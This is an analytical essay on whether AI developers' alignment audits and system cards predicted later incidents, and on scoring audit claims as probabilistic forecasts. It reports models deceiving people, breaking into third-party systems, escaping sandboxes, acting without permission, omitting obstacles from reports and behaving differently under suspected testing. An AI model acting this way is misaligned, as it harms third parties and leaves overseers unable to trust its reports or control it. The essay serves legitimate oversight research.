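Anthropic now considers removing the alignment environments a mistake caused by imperfect information. In a follow-up experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with a larger and more varied set of alignment environments. The new version averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence that such training helps, but it doesn't show that the rejected version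 would have behaved well in the incident. That version had only a few early environments and also differed in how Anthropic treated clarifying questions.

The decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now. But a decline "within normal variation" may still be real, even though the tests cannot distinguish it from chance. If retrained copies of the same model routinely differ by five points, a real decline of four points will usually pass for noise. The gain in usability was obvious to the people using the model, and as with GPT-4o, it outweighed a weak warning.

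Readers of the June card had only a hint of this. Anthropic had asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions, and printed the review in the card. According to the review, staff had expected some of the regressions as likely results of decisions to improve the model in other ways, and the card did not describe the reasoning behind those decisions. This may well refer to the choice between versions. Anyone trying to predict how Mythos 5 would behave would have wanted to know that Anthropic had removed training meant to teach restraint.

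### Testing newer models in similar situations

A single long transcript cannot show how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic therefore built simulated security exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and had an AI auditor simulate the outside world. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both of which Anthropic released later. A second set of scenarios gave models ordinary software tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox.

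| Model | Severely harmful action in a security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in software work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The June card's comparison was a poor predictor of behavior in the security exercise. The card rated Mythos 5 about as well aligned as Opus 4.8 and better aligned than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In the exercise, Mythos 5 was about twice as likely as Opus 4.8 to do something severely harmful, and nearly four times as likely as Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Other results are less clear. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 was the worst of its production models in all the replications, but its own figures for sandbox escapes are higher for Sonnet 4.6. On a separate test of biased reasoning, Mythos 5 scored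 slightly better than Opus 4.7 and 4.8, though worse than Mythos Preview. The card's ranking may have been a fair average over many behaviors that hid a large weakness in one of them.

Anthropic designed the security exercise after seeing Mythos 5 fail at something similar, so the exercise was likely to bring out that model's worst behavior. Other models may have weaknesses that no test has yet been designed to find. Comparing the newer models only with Mythos 5 also overstates their improvement. They were much less likely to try to leave the sandbox, but neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7 on the security exercise.

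The percentages don't estimate how often the models would cause harm in real use, because the auditor was trying to provoke misbehavior and Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks with unclear permissions come up in practice. The tests also had a realism problem. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did serious harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. The newer models did serious harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

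Suspecting a test seems to have made the models behave worse here, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that it makes them behave better. The test may therefore overstate the danger from a model that can reliably tell a simulation from the real world. This is only limited comfort, because Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation in the original incident.

Anthropic now includes these scenarios in its standard pre-release testing. Its November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on whether the model tends to publish harmful content to public software registries, as the contents list in the commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* shows. A repeat of the Mythos 5 incident would now contradict a specific test result, which did not exist in June.

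### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Matching these cases to earlier audit claims is difficult. The best-known case prompted Anthropic to conduct its own search. According to Anthropic's summary, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The Claude models, by contrast, used a connection that was already open.

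The closest earlier claim is in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, which warned that the model tended to go beyond what the user intended. Breaking into another company's systems to pass a test is an extreme form of that tendency. For any case that involved GPT-5.6, then, the card was much like the Mythos 5 card: it was right about the kind of problem but gave little idea of how severe it could be. The card's claim that this happened rarely is harder to check. The Insider reports that OpenAI's agents also interacted in unintended ways with the websites of US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. These are further examples of agents overstepping, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many comparable tasks they carried out without incident.

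The 19 cases are even less useful for judging OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, because OpenAI released Astra in September, after most of the cases had happened.

Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight production Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs. Researchers had deliberately trained this variant on tasks it could pass by cheating. The result suggests that auditors should look for flawed training tasks as well as bad behavior in the finished model, though it isn't direct evidence of how OpenAI trained its models. In a review that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its own training mix for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

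### METR's investigation

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four Claude incidents. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026.

METR has published two other pieces of work on Anthropic since the agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and Anthropic could veto publication. METR's November 5 report covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up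 its own development?* For now, the explanation of why the Claude models acted as they did comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which trained and audited them. But Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can at least check its interpretation of the most serious case.

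## When does an incident count against an audit?

Anthropic had warned that Mythos 5 could be reckless, while OpenAI had published almost nothing about sycophancy in GPT-4o. Recording both incidents as audit failures would hide that difference. To judge an audit fairly, we need to match the incident to a particular claim and check that the claim covered the system involved and the conditions it was in.

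### Matching an incident to a claim

Deciding whether an incident counts against an audit starts with finding the audit's exact claim, which can be difficult. The executive summary of Anthropic's June 2026 card called the alignment risk from Mythos 5 "low", but Anthropic's detailed assessment was "very low". When Anthropic raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low" in September, someone who had read only the summary might have thought the rating was unchanged.

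The next check is whether the incident involved the same system the auditors examined. Besides the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a deployed system includes a system prompt, tools and safeguards, and changing any of these can change behavior. For Mythos 5 the match was unusually good, because Anthropic's auditors had mostly tested the model itself rather than the products built on it, and the incident also involved the model without product safeguards. Those safeguards might have changed the outcome, since Anthropic estimates that the classifier that blocks risky actions in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped 66% of what Mythos 5 did.

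For an incident to count against an audit, the audit's claim must also cover the conditions in which the incident occurred. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses in the internal traffic it monitored, so one security exercise in an outside firm's test environment cannot contradict that finding. Anthropic's broader warning that the model "will occasionally take reckless or destructive actions" was not limited to internal traffic, so the incident is relevant to that warning.

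After these checks, the incident falls into one of five classes:

- The incident *contradicted* the claim if the model did something the claim ruled out, or did it at a clearly different rate.
- The auditors *foresaw but understated* the behavior if they described its kind but gave the impression that it would be rarer or milder.
- They *never tested* for it if they made no claim because they hadn't looked.
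- The incident is *not comparable* if the developer had changed the system since the audit, or if it happened in a setting that the claim excluded.
- The auditors *correctly foresaw* the behavior if its kind, frequency and severity were all close to what they had described.

The table applies these classes to four cases. In the calculator-hacking case, GPT-5.1 used a web tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search.

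| Case | Closest published claim | Same system as the auditors tested? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | None | Same model, but perhaps a different system message | Never tested |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | None | No, xAI had changed the instructions | Not comparable |
| Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 | None in the system card | Yes | Never tested |
| Mythos 5 security incident, 2026 | Occasionally reckless, somewhat more than Opus 4.8 | Yes | Foreseen but understated |

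The table covers only published claims. If OpenAI's staff knew about calculator hacking before release, they deserve credit for finding it, but readers of the card still had no warning. "Never tested" does not always excuse the developer. OpenAI, for example, knew that sycophancy was a risk and could have tested for it.

None of the four incidents contradicts a published claim, but this is only limited reassurance, because a claim has to be fairly specific before anything can contradict it. OpenAI's forecast of emotional reliance in GPT-5.4 was specific enough, and it failed because the measured rate was about three times the predicted rate.

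### Grok's changed instructions

xAI explained the Grok episode in a statement, much of which appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated code that controlled how the Grok account on X handled posts. The update unexpectedly added a set of outdated instructions, and it was live for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline. GovAI calls the change unauthorized, whereas xAI describes an ordinary update with an unintended effect.

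xAI then ran experiments to find out which of the added instructions had caused the trouble, and identified three. One told Grok to say things as they are without fear of offending "people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these led Grok to match earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused.

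xAI also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That is probably too generous to the model. The instructions were mild compared with the result, since none of them mentioned Hitler or Jews, and Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. xAI's experiments are evidence that the instructions triggered the behavior, but another model might have copied the tone of ordinary posts and still declined to copy hatred. The explanation may also be incomplete. PolitiFact reports that xAI had changed Grok's public system prompt a few days earlier, which xAI's statement does not mention.

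There was no published audit for the episode to test. Grok 3 was in use until July 9. xAI then released Grok 4 without a system card, as *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) pointed out at the time. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, six weeks after the episode, and the commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls it the company's first. xAI says it tests each new model together with Grok's system prompt before connecting it to X, but outsiders had no results to compare with what happened.

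Classing the Grok incident as "not comparable" clears any auditors the model had, but not the company. If a few lines of text can invalidate an audit, the developer needs to test changes to those lines too. The safety framework that xAI published in August would not have helped much. According to the same commentary, the framework's only criterion for misalignment was a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK, which a model could easily meet while repeating hate speech. xAI's later *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports measurements of behavior related to malicious use and loss of control.

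### Evidence about a model and evidence about a product

Grok is an extreme example of a general problem. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, propose that every alignment claim should state the level at which researchers gathered the evidence. They distinguish four levels:

- the model, meaning what training put into the weights
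- the response, meaning single outputs to fixed inputs, such as whether an answer is true
- the interaction, meaning behavior over a longer exchange, such as whether the model asks about an unclear request
- the deployment, meaning the whole system at work in an organization, with its rules and supervisors

One paper describes deployed behavior as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is everything built around the model, such as prompts, memory and tools, and C is the context, including who uses it and who oversees it. Suppose one clinic passes doctors' questions straight to a model, while another makes the same model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems will answer a question about a drug interaction differently, and no test of M alone could reveal that difference.

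The argument proves that tests of a model cannot settle how a product will behave, but such tests can still be informative. A model that lies readily under twenty different system prompts will probably lie under another. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that the tests are useful for what they measure.

Two outside coders scored 16 well-known benchmarks on eight features of interaction to find out which levels current evidence comes from. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (this measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). None of the benchmarks tested whether a model helps users check its answers, and only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the model works. Even WildBench, which draws on more than a million logs of real conversations, scores single responses against checklists.

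This result doesn't apply directly to system cards, because developers' alignment audits include long simulated conversations and weeks of use by staff, which most of these benchmarks lack. But developers still run many of those audits without the prompts and safeguards of the finished product.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested whether a model's surroundings affect its behavior. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout under four sets of instructions, ranging from a plain chatbot to one that explicitly had to help users verify its answers. Raters who didn't know which instructions were in use scored 60 transcripts per model on a 0-to-2 scale for helping users verify answers. The explicit instructions raised Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets. Llama's score changed only a little and was highest as a plain chatbot.

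With so few transcripts, the study could have missed a small effect on GPT-4o, but the contrast with Opus 4.7 is too large to be noise. Because of this contrast, we can't correct for a changed system prompt by a fixed amount when we compare an incident with an audit. The same change may transform one model's behavior and leave another's unchanged.

### Realistic tests give different scores

Even when the system is the same, a simulated audit may differ from real use in ways that change the result. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures how scores shift as tests become more realistic. It uses Petri, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator, to audit four models in up to 149 scenarios each.

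In the more realistic version, the investigator drafted four possible moves at every turn. A second copy of the model under test criticized whatever looked artificial in each draft, and the investigator revised it. After two rounds of this, the copy chose the draft that looked most like real use. To measure the effect, the researchers showed the model under test an audit transcript next to a real conversation and had it pick the more realistic one. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit about half the time.

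| Model under test | Ordinary audit judged more realistic than a real conversation | Revised audit judged more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

For coding tasks, the researchers also ran models inside the software that customers use, such as Claude Code. This raised the figure from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

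Petri's overall score for concerning behavior, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was higher in the realistic audits for three of the models and lower for GPT-5.5. In a subset of 50 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same in the less realistic audits, at 0.23 and 0.25. The realistic audits raised Sonnet 4.6's score to 0.35 and lowered GPT-5.5's, so an auditor comparing the two would have reached different conclusions depending on which version they ran.

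Sonnet 4.6 may have behaved worse in the realistic audits partly because it had been hiding its misbehavior from unrealistic tests, but the realistic audits also tested different things. In ordinary audits, the request usually stated the harm openly, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the realistic ones, the harm was part of routine work, and the model often went along with it, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, which it took when it had found wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The realistic audits never produced that situation. They also strayed further from their assigned subject, especially with GPT-5.5.

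According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, another study tested Google's Gemini agents with an auditing framework called Gram and found that measured sabotage fell to nearly zero when researchers made the environment more realistic and nudged the model less. So we can't assume that an unrealistic audit always makes a model look better than it is.

Absolute scores are even less dependable. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.23 on ordinary audits in one experiment and 0.10 in another that used a different investigator, grader and set of scenarios. AI models produced all of these scores, and the researchers did not check the concerning-behavior scores against human judgments, which is another reason not to treat them as forecasts of behavior after release.

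### Hindsight and the search for incidents

Once an incident has happened, it is easy to find a warning that matches it. Anthropic opened the alignment section of its June card with 13 headline findings, which covered recklessness, cooperation in misuse, whistleblowing, invented inputs and hard-to-read reasoning, among other topics. If Mythos 5 had reported a customer to the authorities instead of attacking a security company, people would now be quoting the finding about whistleblowing.

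One way to correct for hindsight is to give the card to people who haven't heard of the incident, along with short descriptions of that incident and several invented ones. They then rank the incidents by how likely each seems, given the card. If the real one doesn't rank near the top, the warning gave readers little guidance, even if it looks apt now.

Hindsight bias is harder to avoid when an audit's wording is vague. If an audit says a model "occasionally" misbehaves, that could mean one task in ten or one in ten thousand, and almost any later record would be consistent with it. The "foreseen but understated" class is especially easy to abuse, because a developer can use it to claim foresight and a critic to allege a cover-up. I would be reluctant to put an incident in that class unless the warning was specific enough to exclude some other incidents that seemed just as plausible beforehand.

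A review that starts from incidents also selects for failures. Suppose one auditor makes 100 claims and another makes ten, and five of each auditor's claims turn out wrong. Someone who reads only incident reports will find five failures for each and may conclude that the two are equally reliable.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. If OpenAI's disclosure had not prompted Anthropic to review its old security tests, fewer known incidents would count against Anthropic's audits today. Another developer's audits may have a clean record only because that developer has never searched. A count of incidents should therefore include how many transcripts were searched and by what method. Even a large search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first one did.

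### A warning that came true

To find an audit's successes, we have to start from its claims and check each one against the model's behavior after release, even when there was no incident. Most of the results will be unremarkable, so they are rarely reported. For example, OpenAI saw reduced sycophancy in GPT-5 both in its offline test and in live traffic, a success that would not appear in a list of incidents.

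The June card's statement that Mythos 5 acted recklessly "at a somewhat higher rate than Opus 4.8" is a more instructive example. Later evidence can support or contradict it because it specifies a behavior, a comparison and a direction. In the simulations that Anthropic built after the incidents, Mythos 5 did behave worse than Opus 4.8 in both the security exercise and the test of sandbox escapes.

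Anthropic also replayed key moments from three of the real incidents with different models and recorded how often each model held back on its next turn. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 4.8 held back about 80% of the time and Mythos 5 about 23%. Opus 4.8 also held back more often than Mythos 5 in the replay of Opus 4.7's attack. But in the replay of the internal research model's attack, Mythos 5 held back about 38% of the time and Opus 4.8 roughly 25%.

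The warning was right about the direction of the difference in four of five comparisons. I would class the size as understated, since "somewhat higher" is a poor description of 82% against 39%, the rates of severely harmful action in the security exercise.

This success deserves less weight than one from production traffic. All five comparisons are simulations or replays, and Anthropic modeled the security exercise on Mythos 5's own failure. The sandbox test is better evidence because it covers ordinary software work. Guessing by coin toss would be right about the direction of any single comparison half the time, so the auditors would need a long run of such successes to demonstrate skill.

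### Does it matter that an assessment is not a proof of safety?

Developers can reply that an alignment assessment documents how a model behaved in tests and was never meant to prove that the model is safe. One of the researchers behind Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4 defended it this way. The researcher argued that the case for releasing Opus 4 rested mainly on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and that the assessment was meant to give people a clearer picture of its behavior so they could decide for themselves whether to be nervous.

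Auditors should not be faulted for failing to find everything. A "never tested" incident reveals a gap in the audit record without contradicting what the audit claimed. Nor should auditors be faulted for reporting bad behavior that the developer had not fixed. If critics treated every documented flaw as an admission of wrongdoing, developers would have a reason to document less.

It does not excuse a false statement about what the tests found, or a comparison between models that later evidence reverses. It also does not protect the conclusions a developer draws from the assessment. The Mythos 5 card includes an overall rating of alignment risk as well as a description of behavior, and Anthropic considered alignment scores when choosing which of two versions to release. A developer that uses test results to make that kind of decision is relying on them to predict how the model will behave.

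The defense also weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained, and a developer can't keep arguing that such models are too weak to do serious damage. The case for release then has to rest more on how the models tend to behave, which is what the alignment assessment measures. The researcher who defended the Opus 4 assessment was unsure whether it had missed anything important, and invited skeptics to look for behaviors it should have caught.

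## How can an audit conclusion be written and scored as a prediction?

Incidents are hard to match to audit claims largely because auditors leave details open, such as which version of the model they mean or how often "occasionally" is. Auditors can specify these details before release by writing a conclusion as a prediction, with a probability and a rule for deciding whether it came true. Once several such predictions have come due, anyone can calculate how accurate they were.

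### What a prediction has to fix in advance

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to their system card, quoted in the commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, an agent that couldn't open a file might not mention the file in its report. The finding as written describes the two tests where the increase appeared, so only rerunning them could contradict it.

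The table turns the finding into a prediction about real work. All the numbers are inventions for illustration.

| What to fix | Entry for the obstacle finding |
|---|---|
| Model and configuration | GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at the default effort setting and with the instructions in force on release day |
| Behavior and measurement | The task log shows an obstacle that the model never overcame, and the final report doesn't mention it. An automated grader, fixed before release, labels each task |
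| Traffic | A random sample of up to 20,000 customer tasks that contain such an obstacle |
| Time window | Days 7 to 21 after release, compared with the last two weeks before release for GPT-6 Astra |
| Threshold | The share of omissions is at least 1.25 times GPT-6 Astra's share |
| Probability | 0.45 |
| Who settles it | An outside reviewer, who also checks 300 of the grader's labels by hand |
| What voids it | Fewer than 5,000 qualifying tasks, or a reviewer who rejects more than 10% of the labels checked. Withdrawing the model does not void it |

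The configuration matters because one model name can cover several quite different products. Customers can choose how much effort a model puts into a task, and Fortune (2026) noticed a disclaimer on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement that its scores were "the maximum at any effort". Someone using the default setting may never see that performance. OpenAI also sells a version of GPT-6.2 Astra for lawyers. The configuration could decide whether the prediction about the obstacle finding comes true, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. The table therefore gives that prediction a probability of only 0.45. An auditor who trusted the two tests might give it 0.8 for customers who call the model directly, without those instructions.

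The entry counts only tasks with an unresolved obstacle because customers may give the new model harder jobs, which contain more obstacles. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for people's hardest projects and charges 20% less per token for it than for GPT-6 Astra. The restriction only partly corrects for harder jobs, because their obstacles may also be easier to overlook.

The window leaves out the first week, when many people are just trying the model out. Williams and colleagues used the same two weeks for their GPT-5.4 forecasts. We set the threshold at 1.25 because "more often" would be true even of a 1% increase, which is too small to matter.

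Rules for voiding a prediction need the most care, since they offer the easiest way to avoid a bad result. Some are unavoidable because a model may never be released. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI scrapped the model's planned October release after internal tests found that it sometimes went ahead without permission and did not accurately report what it had done. Nobody could have settled a forecast of its production traffic. But if a developer withdraws a released model because the predicted misbehavior occurred, the reviewer should settle the prediction using the days when the model was live, since voiding it would exclude the cases that matter most.

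Even careful rules can be ambiguous. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) describes an experiment on whether language models can tell when a reward signal is corrupt. The researchers had agreed beforehand to void part of the experiment if a certain score fell below 0.90. The large models' averages were above that threshold, at 0.921 to 0.987, but the researchers had not specified whether the rule applied to the average or to each situation separately. They admit that they first read their rules "the way that flattered the result". To catch such ambiguities before release, auditors can invent a few awkward outcomes, have two people score each one independently, and reword the rules if the two disagree.

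An entry also needs a date that nobody can alter. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) describes one method: before collecting data, the researchers wrote their predictions to a file, then recorded the time and the file's SHA-256 hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They kept these records themselves, so outsiders still have to trust that the records are accurate. A developer could do better by printing the hash in the system card and publishing the file when the window closes. It would have to print only one hash per release, or it could prepare several files and reveal the one that turned out right.

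### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the predicted event occurred and 0 if it didn't. For N predictions with probabilities pᵢ and outcomes oᵢ, it is (1/N) Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)². A perfect score is 0, and always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

Suppose an auditor makes five claims, each that some behavior will stay below its threshold after release.

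| Probability given | Stayed below the threshold? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes (1) | 0.0025 |
| 0.90 | Yes (1) | 0.0100 |
| 0.80 | No (0) | 0.6400 |
| 0.70 | Yes (1) | 0.0900 |
| 0.20 | No (0) | 0.0400 |

The squared differences add up to 0.7825, so the Brier score is about 0.157. More than four-fifths of the total comes from the one claim that the auditor got badly wrong. A forecast of 0.6 for every claim would have scored 0.24, which is clearly worse. That is the best score a constant forecast could get, and nobody could have known to choose 0.6 until the results were in. Five predictions are far too few to show that the difference reflects skill.

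Scores are comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out that people can improve their Brier scores by choosing easy questions, so it compares each forecast's score with other people's scores on the same question. An auditor could similarly improve their score by logging claims that nobody doubts. To guard against this, the log can include a baseline forecast for every entry, such as "same rate as the previous model", and report how much the auditor improved on it.

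### Why an honest probability scores best

Suppose an auditor believes that a claim has probability q of coming true but writes down p. The Brier score will be (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The auditor can't change q(1 − q), which reflects uncertainty about the event. The other term is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q. So the auditor can expect the best score by writing down what they believe. An auditor who believes 0.8 but writes 0.95 to sound reassuring adds 0.0225 to an expected score of 0.16.

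Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if reporting your true belief gives the best expected score. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the score were the distance between forecast and outcome, with lower scores being better, someone who believed an event was 80% likely would expect a score of 0.32 for forecasting 0.8 but only 0.2 for forecasting 1. Forecasters would learn to round everything to 0 or 1. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that strictly proper rules all have the same best report. They differ in how heavily they penalize particular errors.

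If the auditor's probabilities for the five claims had been exactly right, the expected score would have been the average of q(1 − q), or about 0.134. The actual score of 0.157 is a little worse, which is unsurprising with so few claims.

### Calibration and discrimination

A single score mixes different kinds of skill. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts after grouping the predictions by the probability given:

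Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability given to a group of predictions and the share of that group that came true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share of all predictions that came true. Both averages weight each group by its size. If the overall share is b, base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends on the questions, not the forecaster.

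Suppose an auditor assigns a probability of 0.9 to ten claims, of which eight come true, and 0.3 to ten others, of which four come true. Twelve of the twenty claims came true, so base-rate uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In each group, the assigned probability differs from the share that came true by 0.1, so the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. Each group's share differs from the overall share of 0.6 by 0.2, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. The Brier score is calibration error minus discrimination plus base-rate uncertainty, or 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21.

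Someone who said 0.6 for all twenty claims would have been perfectly calibrated but still scored worse, at 0.24, because they didn't distinguish safer claims from riskier ones. A reputation for calibration can therefore be misleading. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that when most events are unlikely, quoting the base rate can produce better calibration than a real attempt to predict them.

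Discrimination is the harder of the two skills to acquire. An auditor whose 0.9 predictions come true 80% of the time can start saying 0.8, and this auditor would have scored 0.20 with the probabilities for both groups corrected. That kind of adjustment doesn't help an auditor who can't tell which claims are risky. The split is only useful when each group contains a reasonable number of claims. In the earlier example every claim had a different probability, so each group would contain one claim and we would learn nothing from the calculation.

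### Rare events and the log score

The Brier score works well for claims that could easily go either way, but less well for serious misbehavior, which is usually rare. Suppose one auditor gives a kind of sabotage a probability of 0.001, another gives it 0.0001, and it then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.9980 and 0.9998, almost the same, although the second auditor thought the sabotage ten times less likely.

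The log score separates the two auditors. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so if the sabotage happens, they score 6.9 and 9.2 (using natural logarithms). Each further tenfold drop in that probability adds 2.3 to the score. If the sabotage doesn't happen, both auditors score close to zero under either rule, so even the log score provides little information about rare events until one occurs.

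The Brier score can also favor a forecast that most people would call a serious mistake. If an event has a true probability of 1/10, a forecast of 0 gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 1/4, because it is off by 0.1 rather than 0.15. Under the log score, the forecast of 0 would get an infinite penalty the first time the event happened. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes from this example that the Brier score can't be trusted to decide which of two forecasts is better. That conclusion is too broad for claims with middling probabilities, where the two scores differ much less, but the example is a good reason not to rely on the Brier score for rare harms.

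Seismologists also have to choose between the Brier score and the log score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the two for an event with a true probability of 0.001. Both give the best expected score to a forecast of 0.001. The Brier score depends on the absolute error, so forecasts of 0 and 0.002 do equally well on average, while the log score penalizes overconfidence heavily. The paper suggests that the log score may be better when people use forecasts to trigger alarms and overconfidence could lead to deaths. The same reasoning applies to an audit that informs a release decision.

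Averaging Brier scores across rare and ordinary events can also hide how well a forecaster predicts the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 that have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the rest scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but improves moderately on the 50% questions scores about 0.1, which looks better. An audit log should therefore score predictions about catastrophic behavior separately from predictions about, for example, tone.

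With the log score, one forecast of exactly zero can ruin a whole record. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* found that forecasts of 0 and 1 were not uncommon in its data and would have needed adjusting before a log score could be used. Setting a minimum probability in advance, such as one in 100,000, can avoid this problem.

### Scoring a rate

Many audit conclusions are about how often a behavior occurs. Turning that rate into a yes-or-no question loses information, because a behavior that barely crosses the threshold counts the same as one that exceeds it tenfold. The log score can be applied to the rate directly.

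Suppose an auditor forecasts that a fraction p of responses will show a behavior. Afterwards a grader checks N responses and flags K of them. Each flagged response adds −log p to the score, and each of the others adds −log(1 − p), so the total is

L(p) = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)].

This is the binomial negative log-likelihood, the rule OpenAI used to test its GPT-5.4 forecasts. The full binomial formula also includes a factor for the number of orders in which K flags could occur, but that factor doesn't depend on p, so it doesn't affect any comparison between forecasts.

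If r is the observed rate, K/N, then the score divided by N has slope (p − r)/[p(1 − p)] with respect to p. The slope is negative when p is below r and positive when p is above it, so the best (lowest) score is at p = r. Before the results are in, the expected value of r is the true rate, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating their honest estimate of that rate.

Suppose the grader flags 20 of 100,000 responses. The table shows how much worse several forecasts score than a perfect one.

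| Forecast per 100,000 | Extra score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28.1 |
| 10 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 134 |

A log score penalizes a forecast of twice the true figure more than a forecast of half the true figure, and the gap is much wider when the error is tenfold. It therefore doesn't always penalize understated danger most, which is one reason to also report the factor by which each forecast missed, as Williams and colleagues did.

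The formula also assumes the responses are independent. If one customer's automated script produced 15 of the 20 flagged responses, there were closer to six separate events than twenty. Sampling at most one response per customer would largely solve this.

When a test finds no cases of a behavior, forecasting a rate of zero would bring an infinite penalty if the behavior occurred even once. Williams and colleagues avoided this with a standard correction called Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces the observed rate K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1). The correction raises a zero forecast more when the test is smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases. The corrected forecast would be about 1% if the test had 50 cases and 0.05% if it had 1,000.

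### Chan's prediction evaluations

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Alan Chan of GovAI proposed testing how well AI developers can predict their own models' behaviour. He credits an earlier blog post with briefly discussing the idea, but he set out a procedure for the test and a use for it in regulation.

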